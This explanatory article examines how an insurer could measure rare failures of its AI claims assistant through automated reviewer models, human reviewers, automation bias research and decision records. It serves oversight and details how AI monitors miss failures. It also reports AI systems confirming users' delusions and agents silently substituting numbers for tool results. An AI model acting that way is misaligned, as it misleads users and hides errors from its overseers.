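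The top of the fraction is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate. If the insurer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.49% when it is really 0.5%, the estimated failure rate doubles, to about two in 10,000. If it believes the rate is 0.51%, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how often peer reviewers made similar comments, and sets negative estimates to zero. It estimates the false-alarm rate from 94 pairs of comments, three of which the model wrongly judged similar. With so few pairs, the true rate could be below 1% or as high as 9%.

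To estimate the failure rate to within 20%, the insurer would have to measure its false-alarm rate to within about 0.002 percentage points. People would have to check more than 50 million correct outcomes to do that, but they could estimate the failure rate just as precisely by checking 960,000 random cases and counting the failures.

Prediction-powered inference uses the reviewer more cautiously. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a model's predictions for many cases with true labels for a few, without assuming anything about the quality of the model. If a failure and a flag each count as 1, and their absence as 0, the estimated failure rate is:

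λ × (flag rate for the unchecked cases) + average of (failure − λ × flag) for the checked cases

The second term uses the checked cases to correct for the reviewer's mistakes. The number λ determines how much the estimate relies on the reviewer, and at zero the flags have no effect. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, even if the predictions are biased, and that with a well-chosen λ it is never less precise than an estimate from the checked cases alone.

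This safe method barely helps the insurer, though. With λ = 1, the staff would have to check about 50 times as many cases as they would without the reviewer. Even the best value of λ, about 0.02, reduces the reading by less than 2%. The reviewer raises about 50 false alarms for every failure, so the flag rate is a poor measure of the number of failures. If the assistant failed in 10% of interactions, the same reviewer would save about 90% of the reading.

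The flags are more useful for deciding which cases to read. In the stratified sampling described earlier, the insurer could treat flagged and unflagged interactions as two groups. Its staff could read enough flagged cases in about a day to estimate the number of failures among them to within 20%. But they would know very little about the failures the reviewer misses. Even if they read 30,000 unflagged cases over six days and found no failures, there could still be almost 1,000 missed failures a day, by the rule of three. The insurer would then have no good evidence that its reviewer catches even half of all failures, let alone 95%.

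Its error rates can also change when the assistant is updated. A new version may make mistakes that are harder to recognise, or phrase correct refusals in a way that looks suspicious. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.49% to 0.5% after an update and the insurer kept using the old figure, it would conclude that failures had roughly doubled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when people measure a reviewer's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. He measures a reviewer's quality by Youden's J, its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. (He counts correct answers instead of failures, which doesn't change J.) On a set of biology questions, the model Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 but only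 0.09 when it judged answers from Gemma 3. In one such comparison, reusing error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

Fiedler sensibly recommends reporting J before anyone trusts a corrected estimate, but this is not enough when failures are rare. The insurer's reviewer has a J of 0.945, far better than any in his biology test, and the correction still does not work.

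### High agreement, poor detection

Developers often report how often a reviewer agrees with people, but this means little when nearly all outcomes are correct. A reviewer that never flagged anything would judge 99.99% of the insurer's interactions correctly, while the one that finds 950 failures a day judges only 99.5% correctly.

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label:

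κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) show how much the two measures can differ. They gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that was wrong 15% of the time, then used simple automatic rules to label what the agents had done. One rule, meant to detect whether an agent had verified a result, counted any repeated calculation as a check.

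To check this rule, one of the researchers labelled 81 traces, the step-by-step records of the agents' work. The rule and the researcher agreed on 67 (82.7%), but kappa was only 0.29. The researcher found real verification in just six traces, so labelling every trace "not verified" would have produced agreement on 75. The rule detected four of the six and wrongly reported verification in 12 others, for example when an agent stuck in a loop repeated the same calculation. The researcher had chosen the traces and could see the automatic labels, which probably inflated the agreement.

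The human labels were not a reliable standard either. Two annotators judged 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing the automatic labels, and their kappa with each other was also 0.29. If people disagree that much about what counts as verification, nobody can measure how accurately a detector identifies it. The insurer's staff usually have a clearer standard in the policy wording, but they may disagree just as much about whether damage was "gradual".

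Another detector looked for agents that silently replaced a wrong calculator result with a different number. By the blind annotators' judgments, 75–87% of its flags were right, and it caught 50–71% of the real cases. The 75–87% figure would not hold for the insurer, because silent replacements were common in this experiment. If they were rare, a detector with the same error rates would produce mostly false alarms.

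Kappa has the same weakness at very low failure rates. The insurer's reviewer has a kappa of about 0.04, which makes it look nearly worthless, but the cases it flags contain 186 times as many failures per case as randomly chosen ones. An insurer choosing between reviewers should therefore ask for the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately, and for the number of real failures used to measure them.

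A reviewer can also detect a failure without anyone hearing about it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, people found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic quality gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate had flagged nothing. The reviewing model had often detected such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. But its form offered only three categories, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". In any case, the gate did not use the reviewing model's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule.

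Connecting the gate to the reviewer's notes would solve only part of the problem. If the gate had acted on every note, it would have stopped 57% of the conversations, far too many for most businesses. The hardest defects to catch also depended on several messages together. In one conversation, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming the order, so a reviewer had to remember what was already in the cart. The samples are small and the researchers work for the company Lumivate, but the study shows that an operator should test the whole path from the reviewer's notes to a person who acts on them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that no correction can recover a failure rate from a gate that flags nothing.

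### Blind spots in common

The assistant and its reviewer may fail on the same cases because they rely on the same information. If the insurer gives its reviewer only the burst-pipe claim, the outdated policy text that the assistant retrieved, and the refusal, the refusal will look consistent with the policy. The reviewer could catch 95% of failures overall and still miss every one caused by outdated policy text.

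In a second experiment by Adeniji and colleagues, AI agents had to look up the energies of molecules in a database that sometimes returned a wrong value. Five models from several developers used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had, and repeated the lookup after only 2 of 718 errors. The same models were much more careful with simple arithmetic, where they could work out the answer themselves. They used a wrong calculator result in 11% of the arithmetic cases and 63% of the chemistry cases. These agents were doing the task, not reviewing it, but a reviewer would also have difficulty catching errors it could not check. Using a reviewer from another company would not help much if it had no other source to check against. The insurer should let its reviewer look up the policy in force for itself.

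Models may also miss failures in answers like their own. When Potts and Sudhof tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled answers that included its own. A model that makes a false claim with high confidence will probably not mark it as an error. This cannot be the only reason for the low failure rates, since Opus also found failures in under 10% of the answers from OpenAI's models. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that Opus was much more capable than the models in the original conversations, an advantage that a company monitoring its newest model doesn't have.

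They also report that Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels when both worked from the same summary of each conversation, which these two models and a third had helped to produce. The two models agreed on 86% when each read the conversations directly. Sharing a summary may have made the labels more accurate, or only led both models to the same mistakes.

In Fiedler's results on the biology questions, Gemma 4 had a J of 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for those of its predecessor, Gemma 3. Gemma 3's biology answers may have been harder to judge, so the gap doesn't show that Gemma 4 favors models from its own family. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to Gemma or Qwen, showed nearly as large a gap, and on mathematics Gemma 4 judged both models about equally well. To tell whether its reviewer shares the assistant's blind spots, the insurer would have to compare that reviewer with an unrelated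 one and with people on the same cases.

### Rare patterns in 1.5 million conversations

Companies that run chatbots face an extra difficulty, because their users' conversations are often private and staff should not browse through them looking for failures. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations with Claude without people reading the originals. Sharma and colleagues used it on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They worked in four steps:

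1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for several kinds of risk to the user's independence.
3. The larger model described the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length.

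The most common severe risk was what the study calls reality distortion, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were following them. Opus found a severe risk of this kind in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The rating describes a risk, so most of these users may not have been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, the study found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. The true rate is probably higher, because people often act on such beliefs without telling the chatbot.

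Reading a random sample could hardly have produced these figures, since 5,000 conversations would contain only about four severe cases. But the figures depend heavily on the reviewer's false-alarm rate. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, fewer than the 1,500 false alarms Opus would produce if it wrongly rated one in 1,000 harmless conversations as severe. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating. On a four-level scale, this measure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success, so it does not show how many severe ratings were right. The first step also misses about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The published margins of error cover only sampling error.

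Large differences between topics are more trustworthy than the overall rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development. False alarms could explain this gap only if they were much more common for some topics than others, which is possible but easier to check. An apparent rise over time is less certain because it comes from conversations that users chose to send as feedback, and Sharma and colleagues could not rule out a change in who sent it.

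Grouping also helps people find the reviewer's mistakes. One rating was meant to identify users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but the summaries showed that it had also picked up users who did the opposite and demanded that Claude call them "Master". The researchers could spot this error from a handful of group summaries instead of hundreds of conversations. The insurer could group its 51,000 daily flags in the same way. If 10,000 of them concerned one harmless phrase, engineers could correct the reviewer, and if 200 concerned refusals based on an old policy text, staff could look for everyone affected. To find those people, staff would need to trace the group back to each claimant, a link that Clio deliberately withholds from the people who read its summaries.

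## Why human reviewers miss rare errors

The insurer's staff probably miss some of the failures they read, though the calculations so far have mostly assumed that they recognise every one. One reason is that they get so little practice. The 60 readers together see one failure every two days when they read random cases, so each of them sees one about every 120 working days, after some 10,000 correct outcomes. If they miss 30% of failures, they will need almost nine days instead of six for a 95% chance of finding one, and the insurer will underestimate its failure rate by 30%.

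### Complacency, bias and rarity

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her point to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that the more a system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in.

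Some evidence of this loss of skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

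Skilled readers miss failures too, and psychologists have described three mechanisms that can cause this. One is automation complacency, which means checking a system too little, usually because it is nearly always right. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe an experiment in which operators were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable, but only if they also had other tasks to do. A reader at the insurer who also answers customers' letters might not open the policy file if the assistant's summary looks fine. This can be a sensible use of her time, but without opening the file she cannot notice that the assistant used last year's policy.

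Automation bias means following a system's advice despite evidence against it. A biased reader opens the current policy, sees that it covers burst pipes, and still upholds the assistant's refusal because she assumes it had a good reason. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. They found both in experts and novices, and concluded that practice does not eliminate complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent bias.

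Even without automation, people tend to miss things because they are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who seldom find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. A reviewer could therefore miss a failure even if she distrusts the assistant and has no other work.

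The 30% is only a rough guide for the insurer, because its failures are 100 times rarer than the rarest tools in that experiment and reading a claim is very different from searching an image. A later study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among professionals. They slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal work over nine months, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%.

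### When the suggestion is wrong

In the best-known experiment on automation bias with AI, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

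| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a category.

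The experiment does not show how many rare failures the insurer's staff would miss, because the AI suggestions in it were wrong 30% of the time, while the assistant is wrong once in 10,000 interactions. A reader at the insurer would need about 1,440 working days to encounter 12 failures in randomly chosen cases. The radiologists had many chances to learn that the system was unreliable, and people without those chances might follow a wrong answer even more readily.

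The experiment's high error rate also makes the overall harm look larger than it would be with a very reliable system. If inexperienced radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, they would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with a system that was wrong 30% of the time. With a system that was wrong once in 10,000 cases, they would rate 79.7% correctly, the same as with perfect suggestions. Sánchez adds that the system was simulated and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

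Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so the drop combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews separates the two by including readings without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The study is small, but it suggests that if the insurer's staff can see which interactions the automated reviewer has flagged, they may read the others less carefully than they would without it.

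In another trial Sánchez describes, training did not fully protect doctors from wrong AI suggestions. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. In a separate experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. Some automation bias may be a general willingness to accept advice, in which case telling reviewers to distrust computers would not remove it.

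### Overruling a system that is right

People can also trust a good system too little. The In-Mind article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by Tobias Rieger and colleagues about highly reliable decision support. When a system is more accurate than the person using it, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone, because the person overrules correct advice. The article suggests that people underestimate such systems, trust human judgement more, and want to contribute when they are responsible for the decision.

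*The effect of known decision support reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that a system was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or told them nothing about its reliability. Only those told "100%" systematically followed its suggestions. In every other group, participants working with the system made worse decisions than the system would have made alone. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) likewise found, in an experiment with 127 participants, that people used diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

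These findings are compatible with automation bias. A reviewer who cannot tell which outcomes are wrong may uphold some wrong ones and reverse some right ones. When the system is very reliable, reversing right outcomes can easily do more damage than upholding wrong ones. If staff reviewed all 10 million daily interactions and wrongly reversed 0.1% of the correct outcomes, they would create about 10,000 new failures and could correct at most 1,000 existing ones.

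People may overrule the insurer's assistant less often than this. The experiment on known reliability used figures of 80% and 90%, and people may treat 99.99% almost like 100%. But to know whether human review improves outcomes, the insurer needs to count both the failures reviewers catch and the correct outcomes they reverse.

### Review in 1.2 seconds

Sometimes reviewers hardly read the cases. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PXDX to select claims for refusal, and its doctors signed the refusals in batches. They reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*. The figure comes from a 2023 ProPublica investigation, which reported that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months. That would take about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, compared with 30,000 hours at six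 minutes per claim. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account.

The claims insurer could use the same method to say that a person reviews every interaction. About 400 people could approve all 10 million interactions in a day at 1.2 seconds each, whereas reading them carefully would take about 120,000 people. The 400 would make the process look accountable, but they could hardly notice an outdated policy text. They would miss errors because their employer had not given them enough time to look, rather than for psychological reasons such as complacency or bias.

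Stanford Law School attributes such nominal review to an "accountability lag". AI output becomes cheaper while people's attention does not, so an organisation's output grows faster than its ability to answer for it. The article borrows elasticity from economics to describe how much that ability grows when output does. If the insurer triples its volume and keeps the same 60 readers, its elasticity is zero, and the chance that someone reads a random case falls from one in 2,000 to one in 6,000.

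A low elasticity matters less for measuring failures than for handling complaints. After tripling its volume, the insurer can still measure its failure rate with a sample of the same size, but it needs more people to handle three times as many complaints. The argument is therefore strongest for individual claimants, who don't benefit from a good estimate of the average failure rate.

Software development offers some data on how review changes as output grows. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code changes in more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI-written changes, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. When accounts that submitted changes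 in bulk are excluded, people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, the same share as in 2024. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the 2024 rate for those changes and to 36% for changes with detected AI use.

These figures suggest that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before while the amount of code nearly tripled, although the measures cover slightly different sets of changes. Among changes from accounts that submitted them in bulk, the share that anyone reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when Bodkin and colleagues looked only at repositories active throughout. Comments per line could have fallen without reviewers paying less attention if the new code was more repetitive, or if automated tools caught problems that people used to comment on. Open-source projects may also differ from AI companies,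 but some people at those companies describe the same trend. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Testing and supporting reviewers

An operator can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by inserting known errors into the cases they review. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener afterwards. The insurer could replace 50 of its 5,000 daily cases with altered claims whose outcomes are known to be wrong. This would use 1% of its readers' time, and after 20 days the insurer would know their miss rate for such claims to within about three percentage points.

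Inserted errors may also help readers stay alert, because they make failures less rare. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again. Suppose the insurer replaced 500 of its 5,000 cases with known failures, and this reduced the miss rate from 30% to 16%, as a similar change in frequency did in the search for tools. The readers would find about 0.38 real failures a day instead of 0.35, despite reading fewer real cases.

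That gain is small, and it might not carry over from images to claims. Readers who expect more failures may also report more false ones. The stronger reason to insert errors is therefore to measure the miss rate, which the insurer needs to correct its estimate of the failure rate. The test is useless if the inserted errors are easy to recognise, and errors copied from known failures do not test whether readers would notice a new kind. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers similarly advise organisations to test people and algorithms together, including on cases where the algorithm performs badly.

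Hiding the assistant's answer until the reviewer has made her own decision should reduce automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. This method could also reduce the low-prevalence effect, because the reviewer decides an ordinary claim instead of searching for a rare error. Software then compares her decision with the assistant's.

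People make mistakes too. If readers decide 1% of claims wrongly, 5,000 random cases a day will produce about 50 disagreements a day caused by the readers and one every two days caused by the assistant. A second person would need about five hours a day to examine the disagreements. The insurer can afford this, but it should not treat every disagreement as a failure of the assistant.

Limits on caseload address fatigue and the lack of time. An experiment described by Merritt and colleagues supports giving reviewers no competing tasks, since complacency depended on the system's reliability only among people who had other work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and teaching them to recognise fatigue. They describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who stop paying attention after approving many requests in a row. The case for rotation is plausible, but the insurer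 would have to insert errors into files to find out how many its own staff can read well. If it halved the time per case, staff could read twice as many, but they would find no more failures if they were half as likely to catch each one.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check, the comprehension audit, in which outside auditors choose a piece of AI research or development and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice and without using AI. Those people must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices, but they need not explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A fail stops the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

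The insurer could adapt this by asking readers to explain why they upheld particular refusals. If readers often upheld refusals without properly reviewing them, a modest number of audits would reveal it, even though the system's failures are rare. If readers could not explain a quarter of the refusals they had upheld, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one they could not explain. If they could not explain 5%, the insurer would need 90 audits for the same chance.

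Expecting an audit might also improve reviewers' work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Dratsch also recommends making users feel accountable, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. But nobody has piloted comprehension audits yet. Auditors might depend on income from the companies they examine, and staff might study the work after learning of the audit. A reader could also explain a refusal fluently and still be wrong about the policy.

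### Where human review still helps

The case for keeping human reviewers is strongest when they read cases that are likely to contain failures. Suppose a reader corrects half of the failures she sees and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct outcomes. The balance depends on which cases the insurer gives her and her colleagues:

| Cases read in a day | Failures corrected | Correct outcomes reversed |
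|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random interactions | 0.25 | 50 |
| 5,000 flags from a reviewer with a 0.5% false-alarm rate | 47 | 49 |
| 5,000 flags from a reviewer with a 0.05% false-alarm rate | 399 | 42 |
| 1,100 complaints | 50 | 10 |

At these error rates, review reduces wrong outcomes only if more than about one in 50 cases is a failure. The real error rates would differ between rows, because people who rarely see failures miss more of them but probably also raise fewer false alarms. The first row may therefore exaggerate the damage. The insurer still needs to read random cases to measure its failure rate, but it should get a second opinion before reversing any of their outcomes.

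In-Mind recommends a similar division of labour, in which the system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to people. This works only if the system is usually uncertain when it is wrong. An assistant that retrieves last year's policy may be completely confident that burst pipes are excluded, and no reviewer would see the claim until the woman with the flooded kitchen complained.

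A large Swedish trial called MASAI, which Sánchez reviews, is good evidence that human reviewers can read fewer cases without finding less when AI helps direct their attention. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those the AI rated riskiest. This group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so its results don't measure how much the radiologists added.

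Even when the right cases are selected for review, reviewers may not recognise the errors in them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection works only if the errors are detectable, overseers can identify them, and overseers have an effective way to intervene. For the burst-pipe claim, the reader would need the current policy, enough knowledge of water damage to apply it, and the authority to pay. If she saw only the assistant's summary, the error would not be detectable, however carefully she worked.

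The task also affects how easily a person can spot an error. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests this is why GPT-4 did not help doctors in a trial with complex written cases. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not test this explanation. If it is right, the insurer's readers should do well at checking whether a quoted clause is in the current policy, but much worse at deciding whether a leak was "gradual".

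Reviewers who see one case at a time also cannot judge how well the system works as a whole. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had handled its alerts one patient at a time, and none could have calculated those figures from their own patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend that other staff monitor results across many cases and be able to have the system retrained or redesigned.

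## Records needed to reconstruct a single outcome

When the woman with the flooded kitchen complains, someone at the insurer has to work out what happened to her claim. How much they can find out depends on what the insurer saved when it handled the claim.

### From the letter back to the claim

The employee who handles the complaint starts with the refusal letter and works backwards. Suppose a colleague upheld the refusal when the woman first phoned. The record shows that this colleague saw only the assistant's summary, which mentioned an exclusion for burst pipes. The stored output matches the letter, so no filter changed the decision after the model made it. The tool calls (the assistant's requests to other software) show that it looked up the right policy number but retrieved last year's text. The claim gave the correct date and described a burst pipe, so the input was correct.

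Each of these steps depends on a different part of the record:

| Part of the record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Input, including photographs | Did the assistant receive the facts she sent? |
| Version of the model and of its standing instructions (the prompt) | Which other claimants dealt with the same version? |
| Retrieved documents | Which policy text did the assistant apply? |
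| Tool calls and their results | Did another system supply a wrong policy number or date? |
| Random settings | Could the refusal have been a matter of chance? |
| Filters and thresholds | Did a rule turn the model's approval into a refusal? |
| Output | What did the assistant decide, and what did it tell her? |
| What the employee saw and did | Did anyone check the policy, or only the summary? |

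Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business software often logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the later processing. If the employee saw only the claim and the refusal, she might conclude that the model had misread the current policy, when it had never received that policy. TechTarget uses "audit trail" for a log of who did what and when, and "decision trail" for a record that also covers the evidence available, what the human reviewer saw, and what the reviewer accepted or changed.

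The insurer also has to save these details as they arise. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance recommends this over rebuilding the record afterward. If engineers have replaced the outdated policy text since the refusal, an employee who looks it up now will find the correct version and won't see what caused the mistake.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that separately stores the action a model proposed, the command that ran and the effect. If the assistant proposes a payment of $4,000 and the claimant receives $400, the records show where the amount changed. The recorder omits the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers and some may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out hardly affects reconstruction, and the reasoning may not reflect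 what produced the output.

*Response to Consultation*, a submission on the use of AI in finance by the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER, proposes the term "reconstructibility" for an institution's ability to trace which data and model led to a decision and who was responsible for it. It recommends that regulators distinguish this from explainability. In these terms, the employee has reconstructed the refusal but not explained it.

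### Proving, replaying and testing

At minimum, a record proves that an output occurred. The insurer can do this without keeping the text by storing a hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if the text does. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that by default stores only hashes of what it sends to a model and receives back. If the claimant produces her letter, the insurer can compare its hash with the stored one to check whether it is the letter it sent. But nobody can recover the letter from the hash, so the insurer would depend on her copy.

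A fuller record lets the insurer replay the interaction. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder with several kinds of replay. In one, the agent runs again but receives the stored results of its earlier tool calls, and the replay stops with an error if the agent's actions differ from the record. This would show whether the assistant's software still handles the claim the same way, without sending the woman a second letter. The description comes from the tool's developer and includes no new experiments.

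Which versions the insurer needs depends on why it is replaying the claim. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes running old inputs through the current system from reconstructing a decision under the policy that applied at the time. If the insurer ran the burst-pipe claim through the current system, it would learn only whether it has probably fixed the fault.

A perfect replay does not show that an outcome was right. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) reports a test on 32 real credit applications in which one AI system reproduced its decisions and complete records exactly in all five repetitions. But the system approved every applicant, including 12 whom the historical decision program rejects.

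The most useful record also lets the insurer test what would have changed the outcome. Staff could run the burst-pipe claim 100 times with last year's policy text and 100 times with the current one, changing nothing else. If the assistant refuses 96 times with the old text and three times with the new one, the old text very probably caused the refusal. At a tenth of a cent per run, the test costs 20 cents, and testing all 1,100 of the day's complaints would cost $220. The insurer would then know what to correct, though not how the model got from the text to the refusal. The test requires the complete input and a working copy of the model version that handled the claim.

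### Why a replay can give a different answer

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and a setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same answer.

Rerunning a request often doesn't reproduce the original answer, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which one large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After a split like this, the model is continuing from different text, so the answers can diverge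 further.

The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that higher precision can reduce this variation but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

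The order changes because servers process many users' requests in batches. The software chooses the fastest way to divide up the sums for each batch size, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The burst-pipe claim could therefore be calculated slightly differently at noon than at midnight. This will rarely change a clear decision, because a tiny numerical difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. It could more easily change the answer on whether a slow leak counts as "gradual" damage. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly found that repeated requests to OpenAI's models with fixed random settings diverged at only a few token positions.

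Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical. This slows processing. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with a better-optimised version. That version also lets users set a seed (a number that fixes the random choices) for each request, so an operator can replay answers that involved chance.

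*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that controls the batches instead. The server reads each prompt separately, then pads the later batches to a fixed size so that the fast standard calculations always run in the same order. The method handled 15–324% more work in a given time than systems that use the slower calculations. It guarantees identical answers only if the model, hardware and software stay the same, so an insurer that replaces its servers may lose the ability to replay old claims exactly.

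*LLM-42* (2026) offers repeatable answers only for the requests that need them, so the rest run at full speed. The insurer would have to choose those requests before anyone disputes an answer. For example, it could include all decisions on claims and leave out questions about opening hours.

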